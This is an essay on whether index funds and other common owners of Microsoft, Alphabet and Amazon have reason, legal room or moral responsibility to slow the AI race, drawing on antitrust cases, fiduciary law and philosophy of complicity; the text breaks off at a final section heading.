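The game also leaves out companies that the investor doesn't own. If a private laboratory raced anyway and took half the profit the two companies would make by holding back, each would be left with 5. If each could still earn 6 by racing, the owner would want them to race.

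The example also leaves out customers. Part of the profit the companies lose by racing may go to other businesses as cheaper computing and better software. In the example, racing costs the two companies 8 in total. If their customers gain more than that, an owner of the whole market prefers the race, unless it causes enough damage elsewhere to outweigh the net gain. An investor that owns only technology companies therefore has a stronger reason to want less competition between them than one that also owns their customers.

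### Whether shared owners change what companies do

The best-known evidence comes from airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) studied US routes on which the competing airlines had many of the same large shareholders. It used a measure of market concentration that accounts for shared ownership. If two airlines each carry half the passengers on a route and the same investors own both in the same proportions, this measure rates the route as a monopoly, while the usual measure counts two separate competitors.

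Ticket prices tended to rise on routes where this measure rose. To test whether the link was causal, the study also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of the fund manager Barclays Global Investors. The purchase put more airline shares under the same manager for reasons that had little to do with fares on any particular route.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, dispute the result. They mainly object that the measure combines ownership with each airline's share of passengers, and that the passenger shares explain the link with prices. If an airline leaves a route, for example, both prices and passenger shares may change even if shareholders have done nothing. To test this, they used a version of the measure that they said kept passenger shares fixed.

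In *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry"*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu reply that this version does not keep market shares fixed and is strongly negatively correlated with them. FORRT's *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, part of an online record of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat the airline study. That attempt is an earlier version of the critics' paper, so it isn't independent evidence against the finding. The airline effect remains possible but unproven.

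Even if the effect is real, it may not apply to owners of the whole economy. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2021) points out that the original study measured shared ownership only within the airline industry. Investors that also own the airlines' business customers lose when those customers pay more for tickets. In the paper's model, this loss outweighs the gain from weaker competition, so economy-wide ownership lowers the margin companies charge above their costs. For AI, that would mean more pressure for cheap, widely available products and perhaps for a faster race.

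Investors' response to climate change is better evidence that large owners can act on a market-wide risk. In 2017, shareholders voted on 18 proposals for fossil-fuel and utility companies to explain how they would fare if the world limited warming to two degrees. Average support was 41%, and three proposals passed. By 2019, 360 investors managing $34 trillion had joined Climate Action 100+, a campaign for lower emissions. Condon notes that these investors advertised their power over emissions while denying that they could influence competition between companies. Gordon cites research by José Azar and others linking the Big Three's engagement to lower carbon emissions.

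It is harder to show that these investors were protecting their whole portfolios. They usually told oil companies that cutting emissions was good for the companies themselves. Condon doubts this explanation because shareholders with concentrated stakes, who should care most about one company's profits, gave the climate proposals less support. But those shareholders may have had different politics or expected weaker climate laws. And most of the proposals asked for information, which costs an oil company much less than leaving its oil in the ground.

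AI proposals have won far less support. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon share many of their largest owners, yet their capital spending has risen sharply. They might have raced faster with separate owners, but nothing so far suggests that shared ownership has slowed the race.

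## Why such owners seldom restrain the companies they own

An owner of the whole market might gain from a slower AI race, but such an owner relies on fund managers and directors to slow it. Both can have reasons not to, even if savers would be better off if they did.

### What a fund manager earns from restraint

In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index managers spend too little on stewardship because they pay its full cost and keep almost none of the benefit. Suppose a manager holds 8% of a $3.5 trillion company, a stake of $280 billion, and charges clients 0.05% a year. If its stewardship raises the company's value by 1%, the clients gain $2.8 billion. The manager's fees rise by 0.05% of that, or $1.4 million a year. Even if the gain lasted forever, at a discount rate of 7% the extra fees would be worth about $20 million today, which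 is less than 1% of what the clients gained.

A team of ten AI specialists might cost $4 million a year. The clients should be willing to pay that for even a small chance of gaining $2.8 billion. But if the manager had to keep the team permanently to preserve the gain, the manager would lose $2.6 million a year even if the team succeeded.

Competition between fund managers further weakens their incentive to restrain companies. If BlackRock pays for stewardship that raises Microsoft's share price, Vanguard's clients gain just as much per share and Vanguard pays nothing, which economists call free-riding. Savers also tend to choose the cheaper of two funds that track the same index, because the returns are almost the same. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each spent less than 0.2% of their fee income on stewardship, and found no shareholder proposal from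 any of the three over a decade.

Kahan and Rock reply in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (2020) that the Big Three should be compared with other real shareholders, most of whom have even less to gain. A large manager faces the same question at hundreds of companies, so it can reuse its research. It also needs to protect its reputation with pension funds, which choose managers partly on their stewardship, and with politicians, who could regulate it. In *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance* (2022), Lewellen and Lewellen estimated that a 1% rise in the value of one shareholding earned the average institution about $129,000 a year in extra fees, including those from the new money that better performance attracts. A manager that earns $1.4 million from the same rise therefore has much more reason to act than the average institution.

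The fee argument is also weaker for a danger to the whole market. If a manager holds $8 trillion of shares and prevents a 1% fall in all of them, it keeps $40 million a year in fees. But if its own pressure has a one in a hundred chance of preventing the fall, the expected gain is $400,000 a year, enough to pay one specialist.

Low fees help explain why managers do little research on AI, but not why they vote against AI proposals, since voting for one costs no more than voting against it. Norway's fund earns no fees from savers, yet it too opposed giving Alphabet's audit committee formal oversight of AI.

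Business ties may explain more. Bebchuk and Hirst point out that index managers want companies to hire them to run staff pension plans, which gives them a reason not to annoy executives. BlackRock has a closer tie to the AI race through a partnership with Microsoft and others, announced in 2024, to raise up to $100 billion, including debt, for data centres and their power supply. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the firm won back Texas's Republican leaders, who had blacklisted it over its environmental policies, while it invested in data centres and gas plants there. BlackRock would lose some of this business if Microsoft built more slowly.

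Goshen and Hamdani (2023) doubt that large managers could restrain companies even if they wanted to. In *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?*, they argue that cutting carbon emissions takes detailed work with each company and coordination across the economy, and that universal owners can provide neither. Slowing AI would also require detailed knowledge. A manager would need to judge, for example, which tests Google should run before releasing a model and whether a delay would make the model safer. It could hire outside experts, but it would still have to persuade engineers who know far more about the systems.

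### Funds with conflicting interests

Tallarita, in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), examines the idea that asset managers should maximise the value of their clients' whole portfolios, even at the expense of some companies in them. He writes about climate change, but one of his main objections applies directly to AI. A manager runs many funds, each with its own investors, and owes a duty to each of them, so it has no single portfolio to maximise.

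Suppose a slower race would cut the value of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon by 10% and raise the value of all other shares by 2.5%. The table shows the effect on two funds run by the same manager.

| Fund | Held in the three companies | Loss on them | Gain on the rest | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-market fund | 15% | −1.5% | +2.1% | +0.6% |
| Technology fund | 40% | −4.0% | +1.5% | −2.5% |

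When a manager runs both a technology fund and a whole-market fund, voting all its shares for a slower AI race harms the investors in the technology fund, and voting them all against it harms the much larger number of people in the whole-market fund.

The manager could let each fund vote in its own interest. BlackRock and State Street already split stewardship between teams, but the split doesn't separate broad index funds from technology index funds. Because broad funds are usually far larger, the manager would lose only a small part of its influence by voting fund by fund. Separating the funds would be harder in private talks, where an executive hears one message from the whole firm. Still, the conflict between the funds' interests is a better reason for voting fund by fund than for supporting the board with every share.

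### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

Even if every fund wanted restraint, directors might not be free to put shareholders' other investments first. James McRitchie tested this by suing Meta's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in 2023, and most of them also held the rest of the market. McRitchie argued that the directors' duty to stockholders therefore required them to run the company for the benefit of diversified investors, which in practice means the whole economy.

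McRitchie alleged that Meta had pursued profit despite harms such as worsening teenage girls' body image and spreading false information about vaccines. He also argued that Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest, because they held so much Meta stock that they gained when the company did well at the economy's expense. If the court had agreed, the directors would have had to prove that their decisions were fair to diversified investors. As a fallback, McRitchie proposed applying the new duty only to companies large enough to affect the whole economy, which would surely have included Alphabet and Amazon.

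Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the case in April 2024, holding that directors must seek the long-term value of the company they serve (Laster 2024, *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss*). He called the harm that companies do to others a serious concern, but thought Delaware's company law was the wrong tool for it. He left the problem to regulation because companies that dislike Delaware's rules can incorporate in another state.

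The ruling still leaves a board some freedom. Laster wrote that directors can and should consider harm to society when it affects their company's long-term value, and that they may not break the law for profit. Alphabet's board could delay a model because an accident might bring lawsuits, new laws and a loss of customers. Condon expects courts to keep deferring to directors on informed decisions of this kind, according to ECGI. The board would face legal trouble only if it admitted that the delay was bad for Alphabet and justified it as a benefit to other companies its shareholders own.

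A company can also opt in to a wider duty. Laster suggested a charter clause limiting the company to business that benefits diversified investors and does not profit at the expense of the economy. But under Delaware law the board must propose such an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and at Alphabet the founders could then reject it.

The decision concerns directors, so it doesn't stop a shareholder from voting for a slower race to protect the rest of its portfolio. It doesn't bind the courts in Washington, where Microsoft is incorporated, though directors generally have the same duties across the United States.

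### What pension trustees may consider

Pension trustees are closer to savers than fund managers are, and the law is stricter about whose interests they serve. In the United States, ERISA, a 1974 law that covers most private employers' pension plans, requires trustees to act solely in members' interests and only to pay benefits and reasonable costs. A 2022 Labor Department rule lets them consider environmental and social factors relevant to risk and return, but doesn't let them accept a worse return to pursue other goals. The department said in 2025 that it would replace the rule. Public pension funds follow state law instead, and some states, such as Florida, restrict their funds to financial factors.

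A trustee who thinks an AI race could cause a market crash can count that as a financial risk under any of these rules, but must show that the concern is about members' pensions. American courts have begun to check this. In January 2025, a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to members of its pension plans by letting BlackRock pursue environmental and social aims with their money. He later awarded no damages because the members had not proved a loss. The ruling gives employers a reason to avoid managers who talk about the public good, even if members lose no money.

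British law starts from a similar position. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), the mineworkers' union wanted its pension scheme to stop investing overseas and in energy that competed with coal, arguing that members would benefit from a healthier coal industry. The judge found that benefit too speculative and remote, and held that trustees must normally seek the best financial return for members. A trustee seeking to restrain an AI company would have a stronger argument if it concerned the value of the fund, which the union's argument largely did not.

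Later guidance gives British trustees more discretion. The Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, concluded in 2014 that trustees should consider anything financially material, whatever its source. They may also act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think members share it and the fund does not risk significant financial harm. Since 2019, most pension schemes have had to state their policy on financially material environmental, social and governance risks. In a 2024 paper, the Financial Markets Law Committee, a group of legal experts, said trustees could consider risks to the whole economy even when they are hard to quantify.

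Trustees must also treat members of different ages fairly. In a lecture reported by ECGI, Condon argues that this bars them from putting people about to retire ahead of those who will retire decades later. This duty supports paying attention to a risk that builds up slowly, but it also protects older members from paying heavily for distant and uncertain benefits. In both countries, then, trustees may treat the AI race as a financial risk, but the law gives them wide discretion over how to respond. A trustee who leaves the matter to a fund manager will seldom face a challenge.

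### The coal case

The legal risk is greater for large managers that press several competitors at once. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. Two more states joined in January 2025. The three managers together owned 25% to 34% of seven of the nine companies named in the case.

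According to the states, the managers joined climate initiatives whose goals implied burning less coal, repeated those goals in public, and then voted against directors or pressed executives in private. Between 2019 and 2022, the price of coal from the southern Powder River Basin in Wyoming rose by 21%. Over the same period, the listed companies produced 18% less there, while private companies produced 6% more. The managers replied that the comparison should start in 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand, in which case production rose.

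Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed most of the case to proceed in August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). He had to assume that the states' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the managers had done anything wrong. His reasoning depended on two laws:

- **The Clayton Act** forbids an investor to acquire or use shares in a way that may substantially reduce competition. It exempts shares bought only as an investment, but an investor that uses its votes to reduce competition loses the exemption.
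- **The Sherman Act** forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Kernodle called it "a close call" whether the states had plausibly alleged one. They had no direct evidence of an agreement, but the managers had acted in similar ways, had a shared motive and had allegedly pressed companies to reveal their production plans.

Kernodle added that moral motives do not excuse breaking antitrust law. The federal government supported the states, and the Justice Department said that the law protects most index investing and ordinary advocacy about corporate governance, but not using shares in competitors to encourage lower output across a market.

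Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million and accept limits on its stewardship for five years, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. It must leave the Principles for Responsible Investment and may not threaten to sell shares to influence a company. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) adds that Vanguard may not use its shares to direct a company's strategy, nominate directors or file shareholder proposals.

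These promises cover every industry, so they rule out most of what Vanguard could do about AI at Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon. It can still vote, but the settlement requires it to vote for the best long-term returns for investors in each fund. Vanguard could in principle decide that a slower race would provide those returns for investors in a whole-market fund.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. They argued that the link between their investments and household electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets" (Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). The judge then narrowed the case but kept claims by Iowa and Nebraska on behalf of their electricity consumers (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*).

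### Asking rival AI companies to slow down together

The coal case matters for AI because a common owner would most want the companies to slow down together. But agreements between competitors to sell less, or to release new products later, draw the most suspicion under antitrust law.

Separate votes carry the least antitrust risk. If BlackRock and State Street each decide independently to support safety reports at all three companies, their similar votes do not prove an agreement. Asking for better oversight of AI also looks like the ordinary governance work that the federal government says is allowed. However, an investor can violate the Clayton Act without an agreement with other investors. If BlackRock alone told all three companies that it would vote against their directors unless each delayed its next model, a state could accuse it of using its shares to weaken competition. This risk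 is separate from the SEC's limits on what passive investors may demand.

A public statement that the race is dangerous would be hard to challenge by itself, but it could be used to explain what the investor does next. The states in the coal case used the managers' letters and pledges to explain the managers' votes. Investors that publicly promise to vote for slower development would be creating similar evidence, especially if they signed the same pledge. Asking for a law would be much safer. Since the 1960s, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint requests to government from antitrust claims, even when competitors make them and would benefit. Goshen and Hamdani reach a similar conclusion about climate change for different reasons. They think lobbying for regulation is the most useful thing universal owners can do.

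Agreed limits carry the most antitrust risk. If an investor carried promises between Google and Microsoft that neither would release a model before a certain date, a court could treat all three as parties to one agreement. Safety would probably not be a defence. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A voluntary testing standard would be more likely to survive a legal challenge because companies could still release models that didn't meet it, but for the same reason it would only weakly restrain them in a race.

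AI differs from coal in ways that could help investors. A delay for testing might improve the product, and AI output can't be measured in tons. One trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts. According to ECGI, European regulators have explicitly allowed some cooperation on environmental and social goals. Hanawalt and Fitch (2026) note that US enforcers have not endorsed such cooperation between competitors. Condon thinks the American claims may fail but have already discouraged investors from engaging with companies. A manager earning $1.4 million from a successful campaign has little reason to risk a $29.5 million settlement.

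### Rivals outside the portfolio

Restraint at Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon would achieve less if other companies took their place. In the two-fund example, the whole-market fund gains from a slower race only if outsiders replace less than about 30% of the lost progress. Tallarita raises the same problem for climate change, because private companies and foreign states produce much of the world's pollution.

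Investors that own shares in all three companies also have indirect stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known private laboratories. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, and Alphabet and Amazon have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. An investor with 10% of Microsoft therefore held about 2.7% of OpenAI. It had no vote there, but it would share in the gains if OpenAI's models overtook Microsoft's own.

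The laboratories also need the hyperscalers' computers. Shareholders could ask Amazon to supply computing power for the largest training runs only to customers that meet safety standards, which would let them influence companies they don't own. But a laboratory could switch to another cloud provider, such as Oracle, and if the hyperscalers agreed to impose the same conditions, they would face the antitrust problem again.

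American owners have less influence over Chinese companies. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and had no public shareholders when its R1 model sent American technology shares down in January 2025. Index funds do own shares in Alibaba and Tencent, but a group of Alibaba insiders can nominate most of its directors, and the Chinese government has far more influence over either company than a foreign fund does. An American owner that wanted Chinese developers to slow down would need an agreement between governments.

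Stock-market listings bring some outside AI developers into these owners' portfolios. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which allowed ordinary funds to buy their shares. Funds gain little control at first, because most indexes count only the shares that the public can trade. If a laboratory worth $1 trillion sells a tenth of its shares, an index fund weights it as a company worth about $100 billion. A manager that holds 8% of those shares owns only 0.8% of the laboratory.

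Listing OpenAI or Anthropic on a stock exchange would not give investors much power either, unless the company also changed how it chooses its board. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust set up to protect Anthropic's public mission can choose most of that company's directors. Public shareholders would get more information and perhaps a chance to file proposals. But their funds would also hold more companies that profit from the AI race, which would weaken the financial case for restraint.

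## On what grounds a shareholder could share the blame

An investor who has good financial reasons not to oppose the AI race can still be wrong to accept it. Whether shareholders share the blame depends on what kind of responsibility they have, whether racing is wrong, and what connects them to directors' and engineers' decisions.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and having a duty to help

Suppose a driver has a heart attack that nobody could have foreseen and hits a cyclist. The driver caused the injury but isn't to blame for it, though their insurer may have to pay. A pedestrian who saw the crash didn't cause it, but ought to call an ambulance and would deserve blame for walking away.

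Shareholders can be responsible in different senses. *Stakeholder Duties* (Sandbu, 2012) uses the example of BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Calling a BP shareholder responsible could mean that they should have tried to stop the spill, that they owe the victims compensation, or that other people may rightly criticise them. An index fund could likewise have a duty to use its votes at Microsoft without being to blame for anything Microsoft has done so far.

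A person can share the blame for someone else's wrong by being complicit in it. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to another's wrong that helps to cause it or could have. People who carry out a wrong together are each full wrongdoers, which goes beyond complicity. Someone who only forgives the wrong afterwards usually isn't complicit. Outside shareholders don't train or release AI models, so complicity is normally the most anyone could accuse them of.

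Sandbu assumes that a company can itself act wrongly, but *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that it is a mistake to treat companies as moral agents. If so, the wrongdoers are the directors and executives who chose to race, and shareholders would be complicit in what those people did, which leaves the question about shareholders much the same.

### What limited liability leaves open

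Shareholders can lose the money they put into their shares, but the company's victims and lenders normally can't make them pay more. Suppose a company worth $3.5 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage. Even if the victims took the whole company, they would be $1.5 trillion short. An investor with 8% of the shares would lose its $280 billion stake and owe none of the rest. In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay for such a shortfall in proportion to their holdings. Under their proposal, this investor would owe another $120 billion.

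Limited liability exists for practical reasons. Few savers would buy a fund of 500 companies if they could lose their homes over any one company's debts. That is a good reason not to make savers pay for a company's losses, but it doesn't show that they, or the fund managers who vote on their behalf, acted well. Sandbu points out that we learn "precisely nothing" from the law about what setting up a company means morally. Limited liability makes the moral question more pressing, because shareholders collect the gains from a risky release while other people bear any losses beyond the company's value.

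### Whether racing is wrong

Nobody can be complicit in something innocent, so shareholders share blame for the race only if racing is wrong.

The main argument that the AI race is wrong concerns consent. A company that rushes out a dangerous system to beat a rival endangers people who never agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it. People do accept many risks from strangers, including the risk of being run over. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, proposed in 2003 that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving mostly passes this test, since most people who face the danger also travel by road. AI in general might pass too, if its benefits spread widely. The extra speed that comes from rivalry is harder to defend, because part of its benefit is one company's lead over another, which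 does little for the public.

Defenders of racing can reply that delay also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If slowing AI by a year held back treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, about 600,000 more people would die. In a world of 8 billion people, raising the probability of human extinction by 1 in 13,000 causes about the same number of expected deaths. Someone who counted only expected deaths would therefore support racing only if it added less risk than that. Nobody can measure the risk nearly that precisely. The calculation also leaves out consent, since a patient who wants faster medicine can't accept a danger on everyone else's behalf.

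Another defence is that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones. If Google slows down, the lead may pass to a developer that tests its models less. This is a good reason to keep going only if Google is more careful and its speed doesn't push others to hurry. Google and Microsoft can't both be right if each makes this argument about the other. The argument also justifies keeping up only while rivals refuse to slow down. It doesn't justify opposing a workable agreement that would bind them all, or skipping a safety test to launch a week earlier.

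Racing is easiest to condemn when a company cuts safety work to get ahead or resists a workable joint slowdown. It is much harder to condemn a company that builds data centres quickly but keeps its safety tests intact. Shareholders have therefore not backed anything wrong merely by backing high spending.

Microsoft can defend itself by saying that it has no control over Google. This defence is weaker for an index manager, which has votes at both companies. The manager still has no votes at OpenAI or most Chinese developers, so the defence partly holds.

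### Contributing through votes and capital

The simplest ground for blame is that shareholders help cause the harm. Sandbu imagines a burglar just out of jail who needs money for lock picks and a crowbar. Anyone who knowingly provides the money makes the burglaries possible. On this test, a shareholder is to blame only if they do something that makes the harm more likely and can foresee that it will.

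Buying existing Microsoft shares does little to fund its AI work, because the money goes to the previous owner and the effect on Microsoft's cost of capital is small. One could answer that investors as a group make the company possible, since fewer people would buy new shares if they could never resell them. Sandbu objects that this would absurdly place far more blame on the original buyers than on later ones. Someone who bought Microsoft shares when it went public in 1986 would be more to blame for its AI strategy than its current shareholders.

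Contribution through capital gives more reason to criticise investors who bought new bonds from Alphabet and Amazon than those who bought existing shares.

Voting is a more convincing form of contribution, because only shareholders can elect the directors. But a single investor rarely decides the result. Satya Nadella won more than 93% of the votes for his seat on Microsoft's board in 2025, so he would have won easily without Vanguard's 9.7%.

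Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* describes a similar problem for shoppers. If a shop reorders T-shirts from a sweatshop after every hundred sales, most purchases change nothing, but a few trigger a new order. A shopper who can't tell whether their purchase will trigger one can calculate its expected harm by multiplying the harm of a new order by the chance of causing it.

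An index manager can do the same with its votes. Suppose it sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that voting against the directors would make a board delay a release that would otherwise cause $50 billion of harm. The vote would prevent $50 million of harm on average and cost almost nothing to cast. A manager that votes for the board anyway meets the test for contribution if it had reason to expect the danger and to think it had some influence. A saver in the fund casts no vote and contributes almost nothing.

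### Taking part in a joint project

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can be accountable for a harm even if they made no difference to it. So many aircraft bombed Dresden in 1945 that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, each crew could deny responsibility. Kutz holds people accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". They must see their own action as part of something the group is doing, but they don't have to want the result. For example, an employee who cares only about her salary still takes part in her company's work.

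Kutz (2000), in *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, applies this idea to companies' owners. He thinks that buying shares isn't blameworthy, but that shareholders become accountable for repairing harm, in proportion to their holdings, when the company can't pay. If Kutz is right, shareholders have this duty, but his argument doesn't settle whether they deserve blame.

Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, thinks this still goes too far. An index fund buys Microsoft shares because Microsoft is in the index. Many pension savers don't know they own those shares, and some governments require people to save through a state fund, which Smith compares to acting under duress. She suggests that fewer than a quarter of investors may assess companies' plans. On her view, the others take part in the stock market rather than in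 any particular company, so they are accountable only for gains that come from wrongdoing.

This argument is persuasive about savers and about the decision to buy, but less so about fund managers, because Smith distinguishes people who own shares from those who control the votes, and most of her examples are about owners. When a manager's staff read a proposal, reject it and vote to keep the board, they know they are helping to choose who runs the company. They meet Kutz's test for plans the board has announced, which at all three companies include spending heavily on AI, but they don't clearly meet it for safety shortcuts the board kept secret.

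Kutz's theory can also spread accountability too widely. In an example from Lawford-Smith, a man wants to clear a park so that his colleagues can play rugby. He shouts at some picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad. Kutz seems committed to holding the colleagues accountable too, because the man did this in support of their game. Shareholders would similarly have to answer for anything an employee did to help Google win the AI race, however little the board knew about it.

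Sandbu bases shareholders' complicity on the idea that the company represents them. The people who set up a company authorise its board to act for them without knowing what it will decide, much as someone might let their spouse choose the family holiday. People who later buy shares take the founders' place. Sandbu therefore presumes that shareholders are complicit in the company's wrongs unless they have an excuse, such as ignorance or having no power to change anything. In his view, they may have to vote against managers or sell their shares, even at a loss. He thinks bondholders bear much less responsibility because they only have a contract with the company and never authorised its board.

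An index fund meets Sandbu's test for sharing the blame simply by owning shares, which makes the test look too easy to meet. Someone who buys Alphabet's Class C shares gets no vote, so it is odd to say that they authorised the board. Sandbu's argument fits Larry Page and Sergey Brin much better, because they founded Google and still choose Alphabet's directors.

*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* bases complicity on a person's professional role, when that role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. This could apply to a stewardship officer whose job is to carry out a policy of trusting boards, but not to the railway worker whose pension the officer looks after.

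### How complicity varies by degree

In their 2013 book *Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin also try to measure how much blame a complicit person deserves. They consider how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. To be responsible, the person must act voluntarily and must know, or should know, that they are contributing and that the other person is doing wrong. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sharing the purpose increases the blame but isn't necessary for it.

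The size of the contribution depends on six things, which Lepora and Goodin would combine into a score from 0 to 100. The table applies them to an index manager that votes 8% of a company's shares for the board every year.

| Element | Question | The index manager |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How likely is the act to be essential, and how much does it add? | Low, because the board would usually win anyway |
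| Proximity | How close is the act to the wrong? | Low, because executives and engineers make the decisions in between |
| Reversibility | Can the person undo it? | Largely, by voting the other way next year |
| Repetition | Is it part of a pattern? | Yes, every year and at several rivals |
| Planning | Did the person help to make the plan? | No, the manager accepts the board's plan |
| Responsiveness | Do the two sides adjust to each other? | Somewhat, because boards consult large shareholders |

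The manager would probably get a low score, mostly for repetition and responsiveness. The book review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* identifies essentiality, centrality, proximity and irreversibility as key factors, and the manager's contribution rates low on all four. However, a small contribution to an extremely grave wrong can still be serious.

Whether an asset manager is to blame at all depends mostly on what it knew. A manager that lists AI among its main market-wide risks knows about the danger in general. To be complicit in racing, it would also need good reason to think that a particular board was acting wrongly, such as reports from former employees that the company skipped safety tests. A manager that had no such evidence when it voted for a board is hard to condemn on this test, unless it avoided looking for it.

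A manager that pressed a company to release models sooner would share the company's purpose and deserve more blame than most index managers, which want only the profits. Lepora and Goodin use a separate term, conniving, for deliberately overlooking a wrong. It would apply to a manager that learned about the skipped tests and kept quiet.

### Benefiting from the race

People who innocently receive stolen goods should give them back. Lawford-Smith reports a similar view from the philosopher Avia Pasternak, who thinks that people who innocently benefit from an injustice should give up what they gained. Those who knew about the injustice, sought or wanted the benefit, or could reasonably have avoided it may owe the victims more than their gain. On this view, shareholders can owe something for an injustice they took no part in, and may owe more if they knew about it.

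A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund has about $15,000 in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. If the AI race adds 10% to the value of these companies, the saver gains $1,500. A fund manager that charges 0.05% a year earns an extra 75 cents a year in fees on that gain. Profiting from the race is therefore a ground for blame that applies mainly to savers, who have the least say over the companies, and hardly at all to the managers, who vote the shares.

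Sandbu argues that benefiting from a company's conduct is not a ground for blame. Traders can buy contracts that rise and fall with Microsoft's share price without owning any part of the company, and he thinks it would be absurd to hold these traders as responsible as the owners for what Microsoft does. This is a good objection to blaming people because they gained, but they might still have a duty to give up the gain.

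That duty is difficult to apply to AI. If racing has so far created only a risk of harm, there may be nobody to compensate, and after a large enough disaster there may be no money to pay compensation. Racing might also have made shareholders poorer, if each company's spending mostly offset the others'. At most, this ground gives funds that profit from the race a reason to spend some of the gains on making AI safer, perhaps by hiring staff to press the companies on safety.

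### Responsibility from power and connection

Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, thought that looking for someone to blame was often the wrong approach. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she examined harms that arise when many people follow accepted rules, as shoppers, shops and factory owners do in the clothing trade. She argued that everyone whose actions help to keep such a system going shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. Their responsibility is greater if they have more power over the system, benefit more from it, have a stronger interest in changing it, or belong to groups that could act together.

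An index manager meets this test more clearly than the others. It needs to know only that the race is dangerous and that its votes and money are part of the system behind it. It controls some of the largest blocks of votes. Its clients profit from the race but could lose if it damaged the rest of their portfolio. The manager also belongs to investor networks, although antitrust law limits what they can do. To meet its responsibility, it would have to take reasonable steps with others, such as supporting a law that applied to every AI developer, but those steps wouldn't have to succeed.

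Young's account also suits a race in which rivals force each company to act as it does. Even if no single company were acting wrongly, owners could have a duty to help all the companies get out of the situation. Savers would have a much smaller share of this duty and could meet it by asking their pension fund how it votes.

Young wanted to keep this responsibility separate from blame. Martha Nussbaum objected in the book's foreword that a person who keeps ignoring a responsibility eventually deserves blame for ignoring it. She seems right. If an index manager believed for ten years that the race was dangerous and never used its votes or spoke up, it would be at fault for doing nothing. This is a firmer basis for criticising index managers than contribution or benefit, because it depends on what they could have tried to do and doesn't require proof that they worsened the race or caused a disaster.

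### The Ethical Investor and the Kew Gardens criteria

The best-known attempt to work out what investors owe other people began in a 1969 Yale seminar on the university's investments. Three of its members, John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann, wrote *The Ethical Investor*, published in March 1972, according to Yale's *Ethical Investing Policy*. The book starts from a "moral minimum", everyone's duty to avoid injuring others and to correct any injury they cause. It then discusses when people must help with harm they did not cause.

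The answer takes its name from Kew Gardens, the part of New York where a man murdered Kitty Genovese in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had seen or heard the attack and done nothing. Later investigations found that this was greatly exaggerated, but the principle doesn't depend on the details. A bystander's duty to help grows with four things:

- **Need:** how serious the harm is.
- **Proximity:** how close the bystander is to the harm, which mostly means whether they know about it.
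- **Capability:** whether they can help without too much danger or cost to themselves.
- **Last resort:** how unlikely it is that someone else will help.

Under the book's guidelines, universities should try to correct a company's conduct before they consider selling its shares. In practice, universities have rarely sold shares over a company's conduct. *Divesting University Endowments* (2026) found that they generally did not divest broadly even from South Africa under apartheid, and that most large endowments have a narrow rule allowing divestment for "moral abhorrence" but have seldom used it. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026), in *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment*, want universities to commit to never divesting. A university that did so could still vote its shares.

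The guidelines also cover harms that governments need to correct. In those cases, a university would use its rights as a shareholder only to urge managers to seek government action. The AI race may well be such a case, because a company that slowed down alone could lose its place to a rival. Shareholders who followed the guidelines would then ask Alphabet to support binding rules for all developers rather than to slow down by itself.

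### The four criteria and one vote at Alphabet

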